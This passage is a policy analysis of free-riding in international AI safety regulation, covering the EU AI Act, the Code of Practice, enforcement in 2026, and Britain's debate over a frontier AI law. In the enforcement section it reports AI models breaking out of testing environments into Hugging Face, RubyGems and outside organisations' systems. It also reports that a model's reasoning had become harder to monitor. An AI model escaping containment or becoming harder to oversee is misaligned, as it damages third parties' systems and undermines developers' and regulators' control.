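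The economist Scott Barrett built much of *Why Cooperate?* (2007) on this distinction. Deflecting an asteroid takes one rich, capable country, and the United States would have reason enough to do it alone. Smallpox could spread again from the last country that still had it, so eradicating it required helping the poorest countries. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on everyone's combined efforts, so it requires a bargain among many governments that each have a reason to break it.

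In a laboratory experiment, Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* had participants contribute in sequence under the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot ones. Harrison and Hirshleifer suggest this as one explanation of why people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, since that theory assumes that contributions are always added together.

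AI safety includes tasks of every kind, so a country may be able to free-ride on some and not others. Finding a dangerous capability is close to a best-shot good. Once one competent team has shown that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, and has told the others, a second demonstration adds little. But any team can miss a flaw. If each has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, and they work independently, two teams find it 84 per cent of the time and three 94 per cent. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, use the term "better-shot" for goods like this, where the best effort counts most but the others still help. They think such in-between cases are common among countries, and their examples range from dike building to atmospheric monitoring.

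A small country loses little by leaving this kind of testing to the best-equipped institute, provided the institute publishes its results and tests for the dangers that matter to that country. Iceland, for example, may be the only country that would test how a model behaves in Icelandic.

Securing model weights is much closer to a weakest-link task. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who gets one copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. If a company keeps copies in data centres in five countries, the weights are only as secure as the worst-guarded centre, and stricter rules in the other four countries can't make up for its weakness. A country where no copy is stored can leave the guarding entirely to those where one is.

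Each government's incident reports mostly add to what everybody knows, because each government hears about failures on its own territory. When a fault appears everywhere at once, the first good report provides most of the information and the rest confirm it, so a government can safely leave some of the reporting to others. But it can't rely on them to report local failures. Nobody in Brussels is likely to hear of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Swiss German unless somebody in Switzerland collects the complaints.

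### When a neighbour's effort brings out more

In the two-government formula, a government never increases its effort because its neighbour has done so. Real governments sometimes do, and weakest-link goods are one reason. If the small country in the table went from 20 to 30 units, the large one would follow, because its extra units would now increase safety.

Fear can have the same effect. Olson and Zeckhauser cite Britain in the Second World War, which maintained or even increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side. In an all-out war, a country may spend everything it saves through its allies' help on more defence. A government might treat AI the same way after a bad enough accident, though no one could predict this from its peacetime budget.

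A neighbour's rules can also make a country's own rules cheaper. If EU law already requires a company to write a safety report, a Swiss law that asks for a copy costs the company almost nothing and takes few officials to run. Strict rules next door also leave firms one fewer place to move to, which matters to a government that has held back from regulating for fear of losing them.

Suppose the large regulator's work halves the price of protection for the small country, with s at 0.1. The small country now aims for 40 units instead of 20. It gets 10 from its neighbour and supplies 30 itself, compared with the 20 it would have supplied alone. Those 30 units cost it only 15, rather than 20. Its budget would therefore suggest free-riding, but its number of inspections would suggest that its neighbour had prompted it to do more. The country supplies more than it would have alone only if the price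 falls by more than a third. With a smaller saving, it supplies less.

### Who paid for NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 1964 figures for 14 NATO members, ranking the countries by national income and by the share of it spent on defence. The United States, which spent 9.0 per cent of its income on defence, came first on both lists, and Luxembourg, which spent 1.7 per cent, came last on both. The rank correlation between the lists was 0.49, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. This was statistically significant at the usual level, and the correlation for 1960 was 0.64.

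But with so few countries, a single one can change the result. Portugal ranked thirteenth by income but second by military effort, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Excluding Portugal raises the 1964 correlation to 0.73, while excluding the United States lowers it to 0.36, which is too low to rule out chance. The table may therefore show little more than that the United States spent heavily because it was a superpower.

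NATO's pipelines and supply depots are better evidence. Members paid for these jointly, with each covering a negotiated percentage of every addition, so that nobody could save money by letting an ally build the next depot. Here the pattern was reversed. The larger a country's income, the smaller the share of it that went on this infrastructure, with a correlation of −0.54. The same governments behaved differently when they faced a different way of splitting the bill, which is hard to put down to national character. (Small members also had other reasons to pay. All the facilities were in continental Europe, where they brought in foreign currency and eventually became the host country's property.)

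The pattern was weaker outside defence. Among 97 members of the United Nations, countries with larger economies met more of their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, one set of figures showed a strong correlation with size, but the correlation in another, which covered only 12 donors, was not statistically significant. Many donors concentrate their aid on their own former colonies, and such aid isn't much of a public good for the other donors.

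Later studies of NATO have mixed findings. Todd Sandler and Keith Hartley's survey *Economics of Alliances* (2001) reports that the link between size and military effort faded after the late 1960s, when the alliance began planning to meet an attack with conventional forces before resorting to nuclear weapons. An American nuclear missile helps deter an attack on any ally, whereas a tank division mainly protects the ground it occupies. The weaker link fits the formula, since a lower s leaves less to free-ride on. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu found signs of the link again in figures for 1999 to 2010.

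A correlation between a country's size and its military spending can't show what Belgium would have spent if the United States had spent less. The figures would look much the same if Belgian ministers had spent little because they thought their army would make no difference to a war between superpowers.

### Pollution at the border

Researchers can learn more about free-riding from rivers than from alliances, because rivers cross many borders and flow in only one direction. A government that cares only about its own people would be strict about pollution upstream, since they will drink the water, and lax just before the river crosses the border.

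Sigman's *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* compared international and domestic rivers, using data from monitoring stations in a United Nations network. Pollution was 40 per cent higher where rivers left a country, according to the summary in Grant and Langpap's *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation* (2026). But Sigman cautioned that the estimates change after allowing for general differences between countries. Border regions may also differ from the interior in population or industry.

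US states can take over enforcement of the federal Clean Water Act. In *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, Sigman (2004) found that water quality was about 4 per cent worse downstream of states that had done so, at a cost of about $17 million a year.

Researchers could avoid the problem with border regions in Brazil because its county borders kept changing. Districts broke away to form new counties, raising the number of counties from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) could therefore compare the same stretch of river before and after a border came closer. They used 5,989 measurements from 372 pairs of monitoring stations. They measured pollution by biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste, which rises with sewage.

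Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent for every kilometre closer a station was to the point where the river left the county. Each additional border between two stations added about 3 per cent. Officials may have caused this by letting informal settlements without proper sewers grow near the downstream end of a county. Local water experts told the researchers that this happened, and satellite images fit this account, as they show lights at night getting brighter towards that end. Pollution from soil erosion, which officials can't easily steer towards one spot, showed no clear pattern around borders.

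Counties don't split at random, and a booming district might both break away and pollute more. Lipscomb and Mobarak dealt with this by comparing places that had all split but whose borders had moved by different distances. They also allowed for local trends and checked that the pattern was absent in the years before a split. The main result looks solid, though the estimates for the last kilometre before a border are too imprecise to be much use.

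Lipscomb and Mobarak are more hopeful about one remedy than their data allow, though they call this part of their results merely suggestive. Brazil has set up committees in which upstream and downstream governments negotiate over a shared river. Where a committee was operating, pollution rose by 0.3 per cent per kilometre instead of 2.1 per cent. But only 339 of the measurements come from such places, and the uncertainty about the difference is larger than the difference itself.

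Grant and Langpap come closest to measuring what regulators do, rather than only water quality. Using samples from randomly chosen sites on American rivers, they compared places within 50 miles upstream of where a river leaves a state with places further inside the state. Water quality was 3.5 per cent worse near the border. The gap in officials' efforts was much wider, at 38 per cent for the oversight of polluting firms and 9 per cent for conservation programmes. Local environmental groups, which can work on both sides of a state line, closed between 6 and 40 per cent of the gap, depending on the measure.

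Governments may neglect harm that crosses their borders, and may also build projects they would reconsider if the people downstream could vote. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2014) found that major dams are more common some distance upstream of foreign countries.

All these governments pass harm on to their neighbours, which is different from relying on a neighbour's protection. Both come from counting only what happens at home, but evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. A town would be free-riding if it built a smaller treatment plant because the town upstream had built a large one, and the river studies don't test for that. They do support the two-government formula's assumption that officials give little weight to people across a border, even when the people on both sides are citizens of the same country.

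## How far EU rules protect people outside the EU

The EU AI Act binds any company that offers a frontier model in the EU, wherever the company has its offices. Whether people outside the EU benefit is much less clear. A company tests a model once for all its customers, but it can turn on a filter for users in Paris and not for users in Zurich. Estimating s, the spillover share in the two-government formula, therefore requires going through the Act duty by duty.

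### Whom the Act binds

The AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (the current wording is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not customers pay for it. A Californian company with no employees in Europe comes under the Act when it first offers its model to customers in Lisbon.

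How much the company must do depends mainly on how much computing power went into the model. Steptoe, a law firm, sets out the two thresholds, which count floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Above 10²³ operations, a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, counts as general-purpose in the eyes of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Above 10²⁵, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which is the legal category closest to frontier models. The Commission can also put a model in that category itself, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. (It needs that option because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.)

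Every general-purpose model brings some paperwork. European Commission's *Article 53* lists technical documentation for the authorities, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk bring four more duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full:

- The company must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
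- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model, and the buildings and machines it runs on, against theft and attack.

These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

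Article 55 requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", and the Act defines such a risk partly by its significant impact on the Union market. This wording limits how far the article protects people outside the EU. The limit hardly matters for the worst dangers, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon threatens Canadians as much as Belgians. But if a model gave dangerous medical advice only in Korean, Article 55 would give the company little reason to look for the problem.

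### The Code of Practice

Most of the practical detail on complying with Article 55 is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to companies with systemic-risk models. Under that chapter, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory first writes a framework that explains which tests it will run, when, and how much risk it will accept, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The company then works out scenarios in which the model could do serious harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may continue development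 and release only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for whatever the tests missed.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model. Afterwards it monitors how people use the model and gives independent evaluators free access to the model's most advanced versions, including some with few safety restrictions. It also reports serious incidents within tight deadlines, such as two days for one that affects critical infrastructure.

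If a company follows this procedure honestly, much of the benefit should reach people outside the EU, because the company has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop further, and it does so before there is a European version it could treat differently.

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list. Developers must obey the Act if they offer models in the EU, whether or not they signed the Code. But the absence of Chinese developers matters because they make some of the best models that anyone can download, and no regulator can make a developer repair a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

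The Code also leaves much to the companies that signed it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that it names the steps at which a company must disclose something but lets the company decide what is relevant and how to describe it. In one of her examples, OpenAI reported that monitoring the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder and less reliable, but released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. That decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI made it by its own standard, so if the Swiss or Canadian government relies on the Code, it is partly relying on OpenAI's judgment.

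Several civil society groups made a similar complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises. The most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and the groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing use and test results.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission's main powers over these companies are to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations of a model (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). These measures can go as far as restricting a model in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it.

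The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. Because the percentage is of worldwide turnover, a company cannot lower the ceiling by keeping its European business small. This is a good reason to accept the first premise, that the neighbour's rules bind the global firms.

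The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it could begin enforcement, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most were about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it.

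A series of escapes by AI models tested the rules more seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Euronews reporting that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, the Office followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

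*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So after four months of enforcement, the Commission had used only the weakest of its powers on the two companies.

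That is a decent record for a new regulator, and a formal question can change a company's behaviour before any fine is imposed. If OpenAI seals its test environments because Brussels asked about them, potential victims in Brazil are safer too. But OpenAI has already failed once to comply with the duty to report incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that the company did not submit a required report on an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with the software repository RubyGems. Brussels has acknowledged the omission.

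### Models the Act may miss

The Act may not cover those escapes. It excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the law covers a model that breaks out of a lab.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this some support, because the systemic risks a company must assess include those that stem from a model's development. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* stresses. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product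 legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

One way to reconcile the two positions is to read the Act as covering the whole life of a model that the company eventually sells, including the months before the sale. A research model that nobody outside the company ever buys would then stay exempt, even if it broke into a hospital's computers. (Other laws would still apply, including those on hacking and data protection.)

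Models that a company uses only internally raise the same difficulty. A recital to the Act, which guides its interpretation, excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and the use does not affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer could therefore use a very capable model for its own research for months without having to report it to EU regulators. People outside the EU cannot rely on the Act for oversight of such a model either.

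A company can also avoid the rules on models by never offering a model in the EU. It might do that with a model meant for Asian customers, or with one it thinks would fail the tests. A neighbour could then receive the models that nobody in Europe had checked.

### Why a company might follow EU rules elsewhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. In its de facto form, companies follow EU rules outside the EU by their own choice. Bradford gives five conditions for this:

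1. The market must be so large that companies would rather obey its rules than leave. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers.
2. The regulator must have the skill and the legal power to write good rules and enforce them.
3. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies have already done what they require.
4. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. Investors can take their money to another country, but most consumers stay where they are.
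5. The company's conduct or product must be non-divisible, that is, impractical or too costly to split by market.

Frontier AI meets the first and fourth conditions well. The AI Act applies wherever a model has European customers, so a company could not escape it by moving its head office to Dubai. The second condition is more doubtful. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has enough power but still needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. The third condition holds for some duties, although American rules on the same firms now overlap with part of the Act.

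The fifth condition depends on how a company complies. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses the term "early forking" for a required change early in development that forces a company to maintain two versions of everything that follows. When one training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a company will not want to pay for a second just to keep its EU and non-EU models separate. If the company can comply by adding something at the end of development, a separate European version may cost very little.

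### Which duties stop at the border

The table sorts the duties by that criterion.

| Duty or measure | Can a company confine it to Europe? | What people elsewhere get |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | No, since the same model serves everyone | Protection if the company acts on the results everywhere |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by keeping a second version | Nearly the full benefit |
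| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, since a thief can use a copy anywhere | Nearly the full benefit |
| Filters, age checks and limits on accounts | Yes, by the user's location | Whatever the company decides to extend |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes | Perhaps a repaired model, but not the report |
| Public summary of training data | No, since anyone can read it | Information, with little direct effect on safety |
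| Delay, restriction or recall in the EU | Yes | A public warning at best |

Testing protects people only if the company acts on the results, even though it looks like the duty most certain to help everyone. Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. It could retrain the model, and customers everywhere would get the safer version. It could instead add a filter for European users only, or keep the model out of Europe. Any of these might satisfy the AI Office, but only retraining is sure to help people in neighbouring countries. Which fix is cheapest for the company therefore matters more to people outside the EU than how good the test is.

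A company often has good reasons to use the same filter everywhere. Maintaining several versions is extra work, and a terrorist attack planned with an unfiltered version sold in Switzerland would be a catastrophe for the company too. The company has more reason to drop the filter outside the EU when it reduces sales, for example because it also blocks biologists with legitimate questions. So the more a safeguard costs the company, the less it will probably protect people outside the EU.

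The Act's confidentiality rules limit what governments outside the EU can learn from its enforcement. Article 55 applies these rules to any information the authorities obtain under it, including trade secrets. A ministry in Seoul can read a company's published training-data summary, but it cannot count on seeing the incident report or detailed test results that led the AI Office to act.

A recall is the strongest measure in the Act, but it may do the least for people outside the EU. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. That power covers only the EU market, so the company could keep selling the same model in Switzerland. News of the recall might be enough to make Swiss ministers act, but a government that had given up its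 own powers because it trusted the EU's could not act quickly.

### What companies did

In 2022, before the Act contained any rules for general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies would follow parts of it worldwide. They thought this most likely for "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and for duties such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They expected a weaker effect on products with regional markets, such as credit scoring. Their only comment on large models that others build products on was that developers might want those products to meet EU requirements by default.

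The leading developers have safety frameworks that apply to the whole company rather than to its European branch, which is consistent with that last prediction. But the first versions came before the Code of Practice, so Europe can't take the credit for this company-wide approach. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Code then turned much of what companies had already promised into commitments to a regulator.

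EU rules might deserve credit for keeping the practice in place. A company under commercial pressure can quietly weaken a voluntary promise, but this is harder if the AI Office holds an unredacted copy and can ask why the text has changed. People outside the EU would benefit too, though nobody can easily tell whether a company would have dropped a safeguard without the rules.

Evidence that companies treat Europe differently is easier to find. Meta's licences for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 (2024) and for Llama 4 (2025) gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU, although nearly everyone else could download the models. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until the end of February 2025.

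Britain and Switzerland also had to wait for Sora, although the AI Act binds neither. The Act probably wasn't the reason, since its duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Data protection is a likelier reason, because both countries have privacy laws very similar to the EU's. Still, the case shows that a company may group neighbouring countries with the EU for its own convenience, so that they share a delay their governments did not request.

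Companies have also varied safeguards by location. After Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI restored the service with an age check for users in Italy and a form that let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training. In one week of January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of real people, xAI and its social network X announced one restriction on Grok's image tools for all users and another only for places where such images are illegal.

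None of these cases tests the duties in Article 55 directly, and no documented case shows that one of those duties made a frontier model safer worldwide. Showing this would require an example of a safeguard that a company applied outside Europe and would not have introduced without the Act. Companies seldom explain their reasons in that much detail, and the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. The lack of a case is therefore weak evidence that the duties have no effect worldwide, but it is a stronger reason for a neighbouring government not to assume that they have one.

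Even a basic comparison of the models available inside and outside the EU is hard to make from official sources. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked which versions were available in the EU. A neighbouring government could learn something itself, at little cost, by sending the same dangerous requests from accounts in Lyon and Geneva and comparing the answers.

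### The sceptics and their critics

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, predicted in 2022 that the Act would have global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. He expected its requirements to spread through AI in products traded worldwide and through large online platforms. He saw much less reason for them to spread through software that a company adapts to each customer, such as a hiring tool trained on one employer's records. The developer of such a tool already makes separate versions and can leave the European requirements out of those sold outside the EU.

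Engler wrote before ChatGPT, mostly about single-purpose systems. Frontier models are the opposite in one respect, because a change to one model reaches every business that builds on it. His argument still applies to everything those businesses add, and to the filters and settings that the developer adjusts for each market. Together, these points support a high s for what is inside the model and a low s for what surrounds it.

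Ben Crum, in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also doubts that the EU can simply export its AI rules. That doubt is reasonable because companies don't yet have a finished standard to adopt. When the EU limits a chemical in toys, a manufacturer in Vietnam can read the limit and comply. The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and regulators and companies are still working out what that means. Other countries may learn from their efforts.

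Vague rules can sometimes spread more easily than precise ones. A company that has to write its own risk framework will probably write one for all its models, because the same engineers will use it. It may, however, write the framework it would have had anyway. So when rules are vague, companies are more likely to do the same thing everywhere, but the EU is less likely to be the cause.

Other sceptics emphasise competition between governments and regulatory arbitrage, in which a company arranges its business to come under the lightest rules. If other countries attract AI companies with light rules, those companies can train and test there, release their products there first and offer Europeans a reduced version later. European businesses may then complain to politicians that they are falling behind, and the politicians may loosen the EU's rules. These sceptics think the EU is at least as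 likely to move towards other countries' lighter rules as it is to get those countries to adopt its stricter ones.

The delays to Sora and the gaps in Meta's licences show that companies will make Europeans wait for a model or go without it, but companies have not abandoned the European market. If they want to sell a model there, they can't avoid Article 55 of the AI Act by training it in Texas. They can more easily avoid the rules with models used only for internal research, which the Act may not cover, because they can do their riskiest research in any country. This is a problem because a model that escapes during research can harm people anywhere.

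Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, describes a simpler way around the rules. He told Soares that market restrictions are among the Act's strongest tools, but a provider can answer that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another. He would rather ask which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggests that regulators might require limits on a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. If such a limit applied in the lab, it would protect people in every country.

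The sceptics are right that nobody has demonstrated a worldwide effect, and that companies can confine many safeguards to Europe. Their case is weakest for training and security, where a second standard is expensive or pointless, so a neighbour can reasonably guess that EU rules will protect it in these areas. For filters, incident reports and recalls, it would depend mostly on the companies' goodwill.

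### What the 2025–26 amendments changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

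The main change was to delay the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postpone key requirements until December 2027, as Massa, Grech and Scicluna explain. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to the consultancy EY.

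Some duties also became lighter. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They only have to take measures to support that knowledge. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some AI features out of the high-risk category, such as those that only assist users or improve performance. The Commission can limit certain requirements where other EU product laws already give at least equal protection.

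One amendment made the Act stricter by banning AI systems designed to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the ban did not yet apply in August 2026.

The amendments left the duties on frontier models standing. The text of Article 53 as of 27 July 2026 still contains all four duties on general-purpose models, and when the AI Office sent its first requests in August, it asked the providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. (Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, but that grace period was part of the original Act.)

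The delay therefore affected the part of the Act that Siegmann and Anderljung had expected to spread furthest. Their prediction about medical devices and software for managing workers cannot be fairly tested until 2028. Any protection that neighbouring countries hoped to get from those rules will also be late.

These dates matter because the most useful test of free-riding is whether a government does more when a neighbour weakens its rules. A government that had relied on the EU's high-risk rules had a reason to reconsider from November 2025, when a delay became likely, and a stronger reason from July 2026. The EU's rules on frontier models became stronger in the same period, because enforcement began in August 2026. A government that was free-riding on those rules had no reason to do more, so if it did nothing in those months, that isn't evidence against free-riding.

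## Britain: heavy spending on testing, no frontier AI law

Britain has one of the world's leading public bodies for testing frontier models, but no British law sets out what a company must do before releasing one. The EU AI Act does not apply to sales in Britain, which left the EU in 2020. The lack of a British law might suggest that the government is free-riding on the EU, but a free-rider would be unlikely to run its own tests.

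### Three years of promises

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper with five principles for AI, including safety, transparency and fairness. It asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, such as medicine and banking. Ministers initially decided against a new law because they thought it might hold back innovation. In February 2024 they added that every country would eventually have to legislate, once it understood the risks better.

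That May, a Commons committee broadly endorsed the approach but advised the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators turned out to lack powers, according to its announcement on Wired-Gov. Voluntary testing was already in difficulty. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports the committee's finding that the new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused such testing, which companies had agreed to at a summit the previous November.

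Labour won the election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim, and the government began drafting a bill. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper from a group convened by the Tony Blair Institute, cites media reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and move the AI Safety Institute to arm's length from ministers.

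That bill never reached Parliament. Ministers delayed it in early 2025, and press reports linked the delay to their wish to align with Donald Trump's new administration. By June 2025 ministers were discussing a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and was at least a year away. Keir Starmer's government also explored a law requiring models to be tested before launch, but the idea lapsed in 2026, the year Andy Burnham replaced Starmer.

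Burnham prefers to start with an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" he wants other countries to accept: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that does good rather than harm. He intends to pursue them through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. At home he has created a Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget added £500 million for model testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

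### What British law lacks

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, is the most detailed official criticism of Britain's framework for AI safety. It identifies ten gaps. Seven of the 11 MPs behind it, including the chair, Liam Byrne, are members of Labour, the governing party.

Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The government has no legal power to access models, safety claims lack independent verification, and there are too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release or report serious incidents afterwards, and ministers lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, better redress for people who are harmed, and more protection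 for whistleblowers.

The committee thinks the institute does good work but does not fill these gaps, because it is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Such cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee recommends an international convention and several kinds of legislation, including a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

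The report's summary does not mention the EU or consider whether EU rules already fill some of the ten gaps for Britain. For the most part, they do not. Britons may benefit when a company fixes a model to comply with EU rules, but the British government cannot count on seeing the AI Office's evidence, and an EU recall would not stop sales in Britain.

### A clause in the cyber bill

The nearest thing to a frontier AI law now before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water from attack. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said that the government was considering how the bill could also deal with AI systems that escape control. One possibility was a way to identify and report near misses.

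The government tabled an amendment a week later. Its purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece (Smith, 2026), describes a much broader clause. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. If a British energy company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill, even if it is based abroad.

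The two accounts are compatible, since a clause can grant broad powers that ministers at first use only to learn from incidents. Much will depend on the secondary legislation. Even on Smith's reading, though, whether the clause covered a model would depend on who used it rather than how dangerous it was. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the clause if no essential service used it.

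Another set of amendments, from August, relies even less on cooperation from abroad. Ministers could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier, or to disable what they had already installed (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The order would go to the British customer, so the foreign supplier's consent wouldn't matter. The government adapted the idea from its restrictions on Huawei equipment in 5G networks.

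The bill was close to passing in late November. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later, the Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass it and to add a review of whether it should cover government services.

### Why ministers say they will not legislate

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds defended the government's position on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he worried Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He thought a legal duty to test models independently before release would be counter-productive, and said that no single country could pass such a law. He argued that much of the AI race is between the United States and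 China, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear.

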